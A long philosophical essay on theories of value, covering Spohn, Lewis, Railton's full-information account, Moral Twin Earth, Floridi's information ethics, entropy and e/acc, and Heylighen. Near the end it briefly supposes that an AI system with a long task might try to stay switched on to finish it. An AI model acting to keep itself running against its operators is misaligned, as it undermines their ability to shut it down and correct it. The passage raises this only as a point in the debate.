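To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that the people on an island either farm or go to sea, and that we can score how satisfying a life is from 0 to 10. Each way of life scores 8 for those who value it and 3 for those who don't.

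| | Life on a farm | Life at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who values farming | 8 | 3 |
| Someone who values the sea | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a farmer's son spends a summer on a boat without coming to value the sea. His life there is worth 3, and he goes home convinced that his parents were right. A sailor's daughter has the same experience on a farm. The farmers and the sailors have both tested their values and found them confirmed by five points.

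Pooling their evidence wouldn't settle which way of life is better, because everyone can accept every number in the table and the numbers don't show that either is better. A farmer who went to sea but kept his values would drop from 8 to 3. He would also drop to 3 if he stayed on the farm and came to value the sea. If he changed both, he would be back at 8. Spohn would say that the man is then in equilibrium, because what he values and what satisfies him support each other. Spohn thinks there are as many equilibria as there are happy people.

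However, the tie depends on both scores being 8. Suppose life at sea were worth only 6 to those who value it. The sailors would still find their values confirmed, since farming would still give them 3. But the whole table would now show that farmers who value farming have more satisfying lives than sailors who value the sea. So a group's contentment is poor evidence that it has the best values, but it doesn't follow that no group has better values than another. The sailors might answer that there is more to a good life than satisfaction, and that a contented farmer has still missed out on life at sea. The two groups would then disagree about what to measure, which more scores couldn't settle.

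Spohn thinks people can be criticized even if their values are subjective. He describes a man who longs for women he can't have and rejects any woman who responds to him. The man's friends can tell him that his desires defeat themselves, without appealing to any standard outside those desires. Spohn thinks something similar is true of societies. Various religious communities may be happy and stable without suppressing their members, and different societies have found different answers to what one generation owes the next. A society that changes its rules may be improving its own balance without getting closer to an objective ideal.

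This gives Clara a way to criticise her town, because she can argue that its values don't fit together. But that will be difficult if people find a life satisfying because they value it. If the town teaches girls that owning land is unfeminine, its widows may be content without any, and the town will then look well balanced. Clara may say that this upbringing suppresses women, but her neighbours will deny it, and they can't settle the question by finding out how many widows are content.

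Despite these obstacles, Spohn hopes and believes that some values are objective. His candidates are basic principles such as the Golden Rule and basic human rights, and he thinks it is hard to say how much further objectivity extends. One reason to start with such principles may be that people can accept them while valuing different lives. On the island, farmers and sailors who can't agree about the best life can still agree that nobody should burn the other group's barns or boats, because both groups would suffer from it whichever life they value.

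### Lewis on what we would value

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a less demanding ideal in a paper of 1989. According to Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He says that a full theory has to answer five questions:

1. What attitude is valuing?
2. What category of things can be values?
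3. Which conditions are ideal?
4. Who are "we"?
5. Is the definition true by necessity or only as things happen to be?

For Lewis, the ideal condition is full acquaintance with the thing in question. To find out whether solitude is a value, a person has to imagine a solitary life as fully and accurately as she can and see whether she then values it. She doesn't need all possible evidence about the universe.

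Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's own name for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". The theory is subjective, but it allows people to be mistaken about value. Clara's neighbours may never have imagined what it is like for a widow to leave the house where she raised her children. If they would reject the custom after imagining this, then they are wrong to approve of it now, and Clara was right even when she was the only one who rejected it.

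The theory's implications for people whose dispositions differ from ours are less clear. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates the issue with *The Simpsons*. We could define the programme as funny if it is disposed to amuse us, or if it is disposed to amuse us as we actually are. If everyone's sense of humour had been completely different, it would have been funny only by the second definition. López de Sa thinks the first is obviously right about funniness. He favours a similar account of value in general, and credits it mainly to Lewis.

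Imagine people who would value cruelty however well they understood it. If the "we" in the definition of value refers to them in their world, then cruelty is good there, which is hard to accept. If "we" always means us as we actually are, cruelty is still bad in their world. But those people could equally use "we" to mean themselves as they actually are and conclude that our kindness is bad, and nothing in the definition favours our dispositions over theirs.

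Lewis went further and held that our values couldn't differ from what we are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts this. Someone might care a lot about having a spotlessly clean house and still doubt that cleanliness has great value. Lewis would ask for a detailed story in which something specific is a value though we aren't disposed to value it, or the reverse. Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can supply one. A believer might hold that humility is valuable because God says so, even if everyone who fully understood humility would despise it. This may be false, but the believer does not seem to be misusing the word "valuable". She concludes that Lewis has not defended his theory as an account of our ordinary concept, though someone could still recommend the concept it describes as a better one.

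On a dispositional theory, whether farming or life at sea is a value depends on who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers what defenders of such theories should say if people turn out not to be disposed to respond alike. If a value has to appeal to everyone, then perhaps neither farming nor life at sea is one. If each speaker's "we" includes only people like himself, the farmers and sailors can both be right, but only because they are talking about different things.

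Svavarsdóttir's description of how people identify value suggests a better answer. She says we get clear about what a thing is like and see whether we experience valuing it for its own sake, at least vicariously. A farmer who imagines himself on a boat may think only of being cold and seasick. If he imagines the sea as a sailor loves it, he may see what is good about that life without wanting it for himself. The two groups could then agree that both lives are good. If the island could not support both, they would still have to decide which to teach their children to love.

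### What an observer could learn

If value depends on what a community actually accepts, it doesn't change when one person's attitudes change, but it can change when everyone's do. A whole community can be wrong about what its rules imply, but if acceptance is what makes a rule good, the community can't be wrong to think its basic rules good. If value depends instead on what people would accept after taking inquiry as far as it can go, or if they were fully acquainted with the thing, the whole community may be wrong today. The value of money and customs, like the diamond's price, depends on minds and not only on the thing itself.

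An outsider can accurately track what a community actually accepts. An anthropologist who loathes the inheritance custom can still report that the town accepts it. Her report will change if the town gives up the custom, but not if she comes to like it. She has to decide what counts as acceptance, because people sometimes obey a rule that hardly anyone believes in, each thinking that the others support it. If she only watched how land changed hands, the custom would seem secure, but private interviews might show that most people had doubts. Publishing those interviews might make the custom collapse, so her reporting can change what she is studying.

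The anthropologist can learn more if she also records people's reasons. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, argues that many disagreements about value are about facts, because if one thing is better than another, something about it must make it better. One knife may be better than another because it is sharper, and anyone can test that. By contrast, everyone with a working sense of smell can recognise the taste of chocolate ice cream, but Alice may prefer it to vanilla while Bob doesn't. If the townspeople say that widows can't run farms, the anthropologist can look for widows who have run one, but if they say only that land should stay with the family name, there may be nothing for her to check.

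Such evidence would help her predict what the town would accept if it were better informed. She could also find out whether men changed their minds after their own sisters were widowed. On the island, even the reports of people who had tried both lives would depend on what they valued at the time. Someone who had gone to sea without valuing it would report a 3, and someone who had come to love it would report an 8. She would have to ask what each person valued then, as well as how satisfying they found the life.

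Suppose the anthropologist did work out what the townspeople would value if they were fully acquainted with the widows' lives. Svavarsdóttir says that whether it would help to tell them depends on why people ask whether something is valuable. If they only want the correct answer, they should welcome an oracle who supplies it. If they want to think and feel their way through the question, the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when they have just started a thriller. Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of theories like Lewis's should understand the question in the second way. In that case, the anthropologist would do better to introduce the townspeople to some widows than to tell them what they would conclude.

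## Value as a fact about what would benefit someone

Lewis's theory concerns what we would all value under ideal conditions. The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, began with what makes something good for one person. He argued, roughly, that something is good for a person if he would want it for himself if he were fully informed, and that this depends on facts about the person's body, mind and surroundings that scientists could study.

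Philosophers call theories like this full-information accounts. They start from the way our wants change as we learn more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that however thirsty he was, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He would also be less tempted to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. In both cases, the new information seems to improve what he wants.

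### The traveller who craves milk

Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. His stomach is upset, he is homesick, and he craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, because people often can't tell this from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better. Railton explains in several steps why the fluid is good for him:

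1. Lonnie wants milk because of how he is made and the situation he is in, much as sugar tastes sweet to him because of how he and the sugar are made.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character, history and surroundings, and who makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. What he wants for himself doesn't matter. He has no use for more information, for example, but Lonnie may need some.
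4. Lonnie-Plus knows what milk and clear fluids would each do to Lonnie, and how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids. He would want to want the fluids.
5. He reaches this view because of certain facts about the real Lonnie, such as his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes and the drinks he can get. These facts make it true that the fluids are good for Lonnie.

The last step matters because Lonnie-Plus does not exist. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of a later book by Railton, stresses that what Lonnie-Plus would want depends on the actual person's dispositions. Similarly, a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because its fragility depends on what it is like now.

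Railton says that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in the fluids, and that a thing is good for someone exactly when it would satisfy such an interest. He summarises a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". He accepts that some people may, because of how they are made, need things the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather call those things immoral or tasteless than deny that they could be good for anyone.

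### Value, water and chemical valence

On this account, being good for Lonnie may turn out to be a natural property, just as being water is the property of being composed of H2O. Horgan and Timmons (1996) explain in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that nobody thinks "water" means "H2O". People used the word for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and they could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O. So even if Moore was right that "good" doesn't mean the same as any scientific description, goodness could still be what a scientific description picks out.

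Railton compares value to valence, the capacity of an atom to combine with others. Physicists explained valence by the structure of atoms, but they did not conclude that valence didn't exist. If anything, the explanation made chemists' talk of valence more respectable.

Unlike the chemists who discovered what water is, Railton is proposing a definition, which he calls "reforming". He admits that someone could agree about everything Lonnie-Plus would want and still ask whether it is good for Lonnie, a question no proof can settle. He thinks we should judge the definition by whether it preserves what we use the word "good" for and whether it helps to explain anything.

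This is an answer to Hare, who saw no important difference between a world with objective values and one without. Railton thinks a realist has to show that value doesn't depend on what we believe about it, and that it can affect what we think and do. Suppose Tad, another traveller, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids. Each man drinks what he wants, and Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Tad does better because his wants are closer to his interests. We can't replace this explanation with one about what each man believed, because Lonnie may have been just as confident about the milk as Tad was about the clear fluids.

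Interests can also change what people want. Lonnie feels much worse after drinking the milk, then buys a bottle of 7-Up because he recognizes the brand. He drinks several more that day and feels much better the next morning. When he is ill on later trips, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and he eventually comes to want clear drinks and dislike milk at such times. His wants have moved towards what is good for him, although he may never have heard of dehydration.

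Railton thinks something like this happens often, since creatures that couldn't bring their wants close to their basic needs would not have survived long. It also happens with interests beyond physical needs. For example, a student who thought he was suited to mathematics may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and find that philosophy is a better fit. If the theory is right, people should usually judge their own interests better than others can, and should improve with experience. They should also agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. But many people never discover some of their most important interests, and a culture can teach its members to want things that are bad for them.

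The story of Tad supports the theory less than it seems to. Tad recovered because he replaced the fluid he had lost, and he would have recovered even if Tad-Plus had wanted him to stay ill. A fact about health therefore explains his recovery. Railton expects that what informed people would want for themselves will usually coincide with their physical and psychological well-being, and he is surely right. But then the way people's wants change over time is mainly evidence that they learn what makes them feel better. It shows that they learn what their informed selves would want only to the extent that the two coincide.

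### From one person's good to right and wrong

Someone who thinks morality is an illusion could accept all this, because it concerns only what is good for individuals. Railton extends the account to morality by moving from the individual's point of view to one that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Roughly, an action or practice is right if it would be rational to approve of it from that point of view when fully informed. Only objective interests count, so Lonnie's need for fluid would be included but his craving for milk would not. To compare two people's interests, an informed judge asks which would matter more to her if she were in each person's place. Railton needs different judges to give fairly similar answers, and he grants that this is a strong assumption.

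On Railton's account, whether Clara is right about her town's inheritance custom depends on what the custom does to widows and brothers, not on how many neighbours object or how contented the widows have learned to be.

Railton argues that facts about what ought to happen can help explain what does happen. If a roof collapses under snow, we might explain this by saying that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. "Ought" here refers to what a roof of that design needs to carry the load. He thinks societies are similar. If a society neglects a group's interests, the group's members may become alienated or lose morale even while everybody believes the society is just. The neglect may later explain why they come to believe it is unjust. If they then put pressure on others, customs may change to take more account of their interests. His examples include rebellions against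 feudal estates and movements for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining.

He therefore expects moral rules to develop earlier and more securely where almost anyone can harm anyone else, as with theft and violence, than where power is very unequal, as with slavery and caste. But he calls his own history sketchy and one-sided, and denies that progress is inevitable. Plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for centuries. The mechanism also depends on people's ability to make trouble, so a custom may meet no resistance only because its victims are weak. Children and future generations can't organise a revolt, so they depend on others caring about them.

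Railton also accepts that moral facts do not give everyone a reason to act. A clever crook may understand what injustice is, agree that his conduct is unjust, and still ask why he should care. Railton thinks the crook ought to behave justly anyway. He compares this with the logical rule against contradictory beliefs, which applies even to a man who has no good reason to search his trivial memories of two old acquaintances for a contradiction. Some realists, however, think a moral fact should give even the crook a reason to act, whatever he wants.

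### Why a physical fact can still depend on attitudes

What is good for Lonnie can be a fact about his body and situation and still depend on someone's attitudes, because desires are natural facts too. Psychologists can study them, and if they are states of the brain, they are as physical as dehydration. Value that depends on desires can therefore be physical too.

Suppose that Pia is as dehydrated as Lonnie but is keeping a religious fast until sunset, and that she would still want to keep it if she knew everything. Pia-Plus may see something good in drinking now, but she would want Pia to wait. On Railton's account, waiting is then better for Pia on balance, whereas drinking at once is better for Lonnie, because they care about different things. This account fails Cuneo's test for stance-independence, since a full statement of what makes something good for Pia must include what she would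 want under certain conditions.

Railton replies that Lonnie's objective interest explains what Lonnie-Plus would want, not the other way round. He compares this with radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might estimate a one in five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the sample explain this estimate, but the estimate does not make the chance one in five.

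The comparison works for only part of the account. Lonnie-Plus resembles Langton's umpire when he judges what milk would do to Lonnie's stomach, since he could get that wrong if he knew less. But his preference for being well over being ill is not a judgement, and without some such preference the facts about the stomach would not favour either drink. On this account, we can't explain why Lonnie's condition counts in favour of clear fluids without mentioning what he would want, whereas we can state the chance of decay without mentioning anyone's estimate.

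The *Euthyphro* question arises here too. *On the limits of idealized values* notes that full information might include the fact that a thing is valuable. Lonnie-Plus would then want the fluids because they are good, but we would need another account of their goodness. Railton cannot take that view if he wants to define value without assuming it. He calls value objective in the weaker sense that facts about what is good for us do not depend merely on what we think about them.

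### Rosati's objections to the ideal adviser

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view" on all the lives a person might lead. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, identifies the objections that a person may have no reason to care what her informed self wants for her, and that no such self could exist.

The first objection assumes that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a man tells his friends all their faults and lacks the empathy to see how this makes them feel. His informed self must feel for the friends to understand his situation fully, and may then want him to be more tactful. But the man himself doesn't feel for them. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her would love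 it.

Railton can easily answer the chocolate example. He asks what the informed self would want if she were back in the actual person's position, and she knows that the actual person hates chocolate. The tactless man is a harder case, because his informed self may want him to be tactful for his friends' sake, which would not show that tact is good for *him*. Railton concedes that giving someone so much knowledge may alter the desires we are trying to discover. He treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change them. But a thermometer that slightly warms the water is inaccurate only because the water already had a temperature. Railton would likewise need to say what the man's good is, apart from what his altered, informed self wants.

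Another reply challenges the demand that a person be able to care about her own good. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this demand and concludes that they all fail. If he is right, tact could be good for a man who will never see the point of it. This doesn't help Railton much, because he makes a similar demand. Raibley quotes him as saying that what is valuable for a person must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. Beaulieu (1997) replies more usefully that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If the tactless man would like to be kinder, his informed self's advice does connect with something he already cares about.

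Rosati's second objection is about comparing whole lives. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute insensitivity changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. One normally has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life from the inside. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Murphy (1999) quotes a related objection by David Sobel, who thinks that the limitations a full-information account removes help shape our ability to value things.

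Railton suggests in a note that we could reach the ideal in small steps. We know fairly well what Lonnie would want if he learned about milk, so perhaps we could work out what he would want if he learned one more thing, and then another. Railton admits that this works only if the order of learning makes no difference. With whole lives, the order probably does matter. A woman who learns what it is like to be a nun before she learns what it is like to be an actress may see the theatre differently than if she had learned them in the reverse order.

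The best reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only when "full information" means knowing everything about one's options. Rosati might accept an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. Such an account would avoid the adviser with no character, but it could give the wrong answer when nobody can discover an important fact. If a well contained a poison that no one could detect, drinking from it would still be bad for Lonnie. It seems better to require every fact that bears on the particular choice, whether or not anyone could discover it. To choose between milk and clear fluids for Lonnie, the adviser then needs to know about his stomach, not about every life he could have led. Choosing between whole lives remains difficult, and there may sometimes be no single answer. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for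 the same person.

### Moral Twin Earth

Another objection concerns the comparison with water. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of them says "Water is not H2O", she isn't contradicting us, because her word refers to XYZ.

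Horgan and Timmons argue that moral words don't work this way. They use a Martian version of the thought experiment they call Moral Twin Earth in other papers. Suppose careful reflection would lead all humans to a theory on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, and all Martians to a theory on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. If each species uses "right" to refer to the property its own theory describes, then a human who says it is right to lie to save five lives and a Martian who denies it can both be correct. They would be talking about different properties, as we and the people of Twin Earth talk about different liquids. But if humans and Martians lived and traded together, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about lying, and would seem to disagree about the same thing.

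In a 1993 paper, Railton explored the idea that a moral word refers to whatever natural property fits its "job description", which consists of all the roles the word plays in our thinking and conduct. Horgan and Timmons object that this idea faces a dilemma. If the job description includes a specific moral theory, the Martians' word has a different job description and so a different meaning. If it includes only truisms, such as that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing, too many properties fit for the word to refer to any one of them.

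This objection applies mainly to Railton's account of right and wrong. If Martians thrived on milk when dehydrated, milk would be good for a Martian and bad for Lonnie, and everyone could agree on that. Railton could also say that in 1986 he was recommending a way of using moral words, not reporting what they already mean. He could recommend it to Martians too, although they might not accept it.

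Dowell (2014) gives a more general reply in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*. Linguists work out what a word means from how competent speakers use it and which uses they find acceptable. The thought experiment relies instead on our judgements about an imaginary language that we don't speak. Dowell argues that knowing how to use "right" in English gives us no special ability to tell whether a word in that language means the same. Theories of meaning are empirical, like theories in biology, and we don't expect armchair judgements about what counts as a biological process to settle questions in biology. She concludes that our judgements about the imaginary language should carry no weight.

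Dowell's reply is strong as a point about meaning. But if a human and a Martian had to decide together whether to tell the lie, they could agree that it is right in the human sense and wrong in the Martian sense and still not know what to do. They could use Railton's theory to work out which natural facts each of them is talking about, but not which of those facts should guide them. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also raises the problem within a single person's thoughts, so Dowell's point about foreign languages may not answer every version.

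### Finding out that one was wrong about someone's good

What is good for Lonnie doesn't change when he merely stops craving milk or starts craving coffee, but it may change if he comes to care about different things and would still care about them if fully informed. A whole community could be wrong about what is good for him, for instance if everyone in his hotel, including Lonnie, believed that milk cures travellers. This kind of value could not exist without minds. Railton says it "exists only because humans do", although he thinks the facts about it are as objective as facts about stones. Whether something is good for someone depends on circumstances as well as on the thing itself, as being "better" does in Moore's evolutionary sense. The same bottle of 7-Up may do nothing for a traveller who has had plenty to drink.

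Suppose a friend of Lonnie's recommends milk. If Lonnie drinks it and gets worse, the friend has evidence that she was wrong. If he drinks 7-Up and gets better, she has evidence that 7-Up helps, but she doesn't yet know why. She may credit the lime flavour or the bubbles and recommend a lime sorbet next time. She could find out that it was the fluid that helped by having him try plain water. Lonnie's habit of buying 7-Up shows that someone can learn to choose well without understanding what makes the choice good.

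Her advice tracks Lonnie's good if it changes when his condition does, but not just because she has stopped liking 7-Up. She should stop urging him to drink once he has recovered. But how he feels is only a rough guide to his good. A drink may taste good and do harm that appears years later. Railton also warns that human motives evolved in conditions quite different from ours, so what people are driven towards may not be what would please them most.

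She can also tell Lonnie what she has learned and see whether he still wants the milk. Knowing this makes him slightly more like Lonnie-Plus, though his answer may depend on his mood or on how well she explains it. With Pia, telling her matters more than watching her recover. If a nurse persuaded Pia to drink before sunset, she would soon feel stronger, and the nurse might think this proved him right. He would learn he was wrong only if he explained what dehydration was doing to her and found that she still wished she had waited.

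## Value as physical order or entropy

Railton treats a person's good as a natural fact that consists partly in what the person would want. Other writers have looked for value in the way matter is organised, whether or not anyone wants anything. If they are right, a stone or a bacterium could be good or bad in some way even on a planet that has never had minds.

### Köhler's search for requiredness in physics

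Köhler, who had trained in physics as well as psychology, wanted to find requiredness, the way one thing can seem to call for another, outside experience as well as within it. Martinelli traces this attempt to Köhler's 1920 book on "physical Gestalten", physical systems that are more than the sum of their parts. When electric charge spreads over a metal body, for example, the amount at each point depends on the shape of the whole body. Adding charge at one end shifts the charge everywhere until it settles again. Köhler did not think all of nature works like this. Hans Driesch, who thought living things obey laws of their own, replied that true Gestalts occur only in organisms and that the experimenter had supplied the organisation Köhler found.

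The brain runs on electrical processes, so Köhler thought it too might work as a whole. He proposed that experiences have the same structure as the brain events underlying them, a principle he called isomorphism. One of his examples is a man trying to remember the name of a painter he heard about yesterday. The man knows that he knows the name, and he rejects wrong names as they occur to him. Köhler concluded that something outside the man's experience, a trace in his brain, directs the search. If so, a piece of physical nature can require one thing and exclude others. Critics complained there was no evidence for isomorphism, and Köhler always answered that it was a working hypothesis.

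He then listed four marks of requiredness:

1. It occurs only within a context.
2. It does not exist apart from the things that fit or fail to fit each other.
3. It points from one part of the context to another.
4. It demands something, more or less strongly, by accepting or rejecting how things are.

A physical force has the first three marks. A magnet's pull on a nail occurs within a field, does not exist apart from it, and has a direction. For the fourth, Köhler pointed out that forces help to maintain a state of the field or resist it, and do so with different strengths. The comparison is weakest here, because nothing has gone wrong when a spring is held stretched for a year, even though it resists, whereas a pianist who ends a piece on the wrong chord has made a mistake.

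Köhler knew he was far from a detailed theory of value. He claimed only that a slightly unusual way of looking at physics would remove the supposed gap between facts and values. The similarities may help to explain how a physical brain can produce the experience of requiredness, but they don't show that a magnetic field is in any way good. If every force were a demand that ought to be met, an avalanche would fulfill a demand just as much as a rescue does.

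### Floridi on damage to informational objects

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes much further than Köhler. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he holds that everything that exists, including stars, stones, books and even abstract ideas, has at least a little value simply because it exists.

To compare such different things, Floridi describes them all as informational objects, which are packages of data together with rules for how they behave. A chess pawn is one such object. If the wooden piece goes missing, the players can use a cork instead, because all that matters to the game is the pawn's colour, its position and the moves it can make. Floridi does not think a person is only an informational object, just as a chemist who describes her as 70 per cent water does not think she is only chemicals. People deserve much more respect than stones, and the little respect a stone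 deserves can be overridden whenever something more important is at stake.

Floridi developed one argument for this view in reply to Paul Taylor, who thought that living things have a good of their own because they can benefit or suffer harm. Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, answers that benefit and harm are just the biological kinds of enhancement and damage. The giant Buddha statues at Bamiyan in Afghanistan were not alive, but the people who blew them up certainly damaged them. He revises Taylor's argument as follows:

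1. A thing has intrinsic value if and only if it is capable of enhancement or damage and its existence as that thing is good.
2. Every existing thing meets both conditions.
3. Every existing thing therefore has some intrinsic value and deserves some respect.

The second step is the problem. Most things can be damaged, but a critic who thinks that a pebble has no value will deny that its existence is good, and the argument gives her no reason to change her mind. Floridi's examples don't settle the matter either. He mentions a geologists' code against painting bright numbers on rock faces, and he sees no reason for it except respect for the environment in all its forms. But other people may want to study the rock or enjoy looking at it. He also points out that moral concern has spread over time from citizens to the whole living world, and suggests that it is safer to include too much than too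 little. That is a good reason to be careful about what we exclude, but it doesn't show that everything should be included.

Floridi regards the destruction or corruption of informational objects, which he calls "entropy", as evil. He holds that people ought not to cause entropy, that they ought to prevent and remove it, and that they ought to protect and enrich the "infosphere", his name for the whole environment of such objects. Because he considers the effect on the whole infosphere, he can say that deleting a computer virus is right even though it destroys an informational object. Floridi and Sanders, in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, tried to make this more exact by defining evil actions as those that move things up an ordering by entropy. *Good* (2017), a conference paper, objects that judging good and evil by the amount of entropy is too simple. Floridi can reply that he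 does not make entropy the final test of every moral question, but then he needs another standard to explain why losing a library is worse than losing a folder of spam.

### Entropy in physics

Floridi says that his entropy is "most emphatically not" the entropy of physics. In physics, the entropy of a thing is greater when more arrangements of its atoms are compatible with what we can observe about it. When heat flows into something that stays at a steady temperature, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature:

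ΔS = Q / T

Here Q is the heat in joules and T is the temperature in kelvins (K), which start from absolute zero. Melting one kilogram of ice at its melting point of 273 K takes about 334,000 joules, so the entropy of the water rises by 334,000 / 273, or about 1,220 joules per kelvin (J/K).

The sum is the same whether the ice was a plain block or a sculpture. Floridi would presumably consider the sculpture the greater loss. Similarly, burning the only copy of a novel releases about as much heat as burning the same weight of blank paper.

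People also raise the entropy of their surroundings. Someone who gives off 100 joules of heat per second (100 watts) at about 300 K adds roughly 100 / 300, or 0.33 J/K, of entropy every second. Over a day this comes to about 28,800 J/K, roughly the entropy that 24 kilograms of ice gains when it melts.

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Entropy can still fall in one part of the system if it rises by at least as much elsewhere. A freezer can turn the kilogram of water back into ice, but it has to release the water's heat into the kitchen, along with the electrical energy it uses. If it uses 100,000 joules of electricity, a kitchen at 293 K receives 434,000 joules, and the kitchen's entropy rises by about 1,480 J/K.

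| | Change in the water | Change in the water and kitchen together |
|---|---|---|
| Ice melts in the kitchen | +1,220 J/K | +80 J/K |
| The freezer makes ice | −1,220 J/K | +260 J/K |

A living body is like the freezer in this respect. It stays organised by taking in food and oxygen and giving off heat and waste, so its own entropy may hardly change from one day to the next while the total entropy of the body and its surroundings keeps rising.

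This is a problem for anyone who wants to find value in entropy itself. If order is good and we consider only the water, the freezer does good and the melting does harm. If we include the kitchen, both do harm, and the freezer does more. If rising entropy is good instead, all these verdicts reverse. We can get every number in the table with a thermometer and an electricity meter, but those measurements don't determine where to draw the boundary or whether an increase in entropy is good.

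### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founders call rising entropy the direction the universe favours, and they draw the boundary around everything. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which one of them published under the name Beff Jezos, argues roughly as follows:

1. Physics makes some futures much more probable than others, namely those in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into more entropy.
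2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all ways of capturing energy, so the universe favours their growth.
3. We should follow the "will of the universe" and help this process to go faster.

The founders say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. They expect intelligence will need some other material to spread to the stars.

The first step relies on work by the physicist Jeremy England. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but doubts that it supports such broad conclusions. His equation compares two states a system might end up in. Other things being equal, the state that turns more work into waste heat is more likely. But the result also depends on how close each state is to equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much the waste heat varies from one route to another.

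These other factors can easily decide the outcome. If a tree grows on a patch of soil, its leaves catch sunlight, and the energy eventually becomes heat. Without the tree, the sunlight heats the soil directly, so this part of the equation hardly favours the tree. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, yet it has no life. The equation also assumes that something outside the system supplies usable energy. As far as anyone knows, nothing does this for the universe as a whole, so the equation does not apply to the one system whose "will" the founders want us to follow.

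Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that we should help. It was also natural for many children to die in infancy, and few people think doctors were wrong to interfere. A reader of the founders' text made a similar point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The founders could answer that she will contribute more to the growth of civilisation alive than dead, but nobody needs to estimate her contribution before deciding that she should be treated.

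The text suggests that the founders care about something other than entropy. They first write about turning free energy into entropy, but later about turning it into "utility". A forest fire produces plenty of entropy but little utility. The founders also tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies" without consciousness, because conscious systems will outcompete them. This is reassuring only if consciousness is worth having. If it is, thermodynamics could at most predict whether there will be more of it, and the founders would still need to explain why it is good.

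### Organisms that maintain themselves

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines value relative to the individual organism. A thirsty animal looks for water and a plant sends its roots deeper, but a river that runs low in a drought does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen explains the difference by autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"). An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, and it dies if this process stops. To survive, it must take in low-entropy resources such as food and sunlight and get rid of high-entropy waste. Whatever helps this process is good for the organism and whatever hinders it is bad, and Heylighen thinks all value began with this distinction.

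Natural selection then gave organisms ways to detect good and bad conditions before it was too late. An animal spits out a bitter berry instead of waiting to find out whether it is poisonous. A bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer, although few people would say that it has desires. These mechanisms can go wrong, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. This gives Heylighen an advantage over the founders of e/acc, because he can say that an organism is making a mistake, whereas a universe that always does what it is most likely to do can't make one.

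Heylighen concludes that present AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". They learn to imitate human judgements from text and feedback, but they do not produce their own parts, and data-centre staff keep them powered. If the power failed, he says, the system would stop and would not try to restore the power. He doesn't rule out that someone could one day build a self-maintaining artificial system.

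Heylighen's remark about the power supply is weaker evidence than his point about self-production. A system with a long task might try to stay switched on to finish it. He could accept this, since he allows that AI can form goals that serve a goal someone has given it. Staying on would then be valuable to the system only as a means to finishing the task. But then we can't tell whether a system has inherent values just by seeing whether it protects itself.

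### From a quantity to a reason

All these proposals face the objection that measuring a quantity doesn't give anyone a reason to increase it. A physicist could work out how much entropy a house fire would produce and still ask what would be bad about the fire. She would probably mention the people inside, or their home, before the entropy.

Someone who identifies goodness with low entropy could reply that people once asked whether water was H2O, and it turned out to be. But discovering that water is H2O explained a great deal about how water behaves, and entropy does not explain much about what is good. A birth, a murder and a game of tennis all increase total entropy, and we can't tell from the amounts which of them we should welcome.

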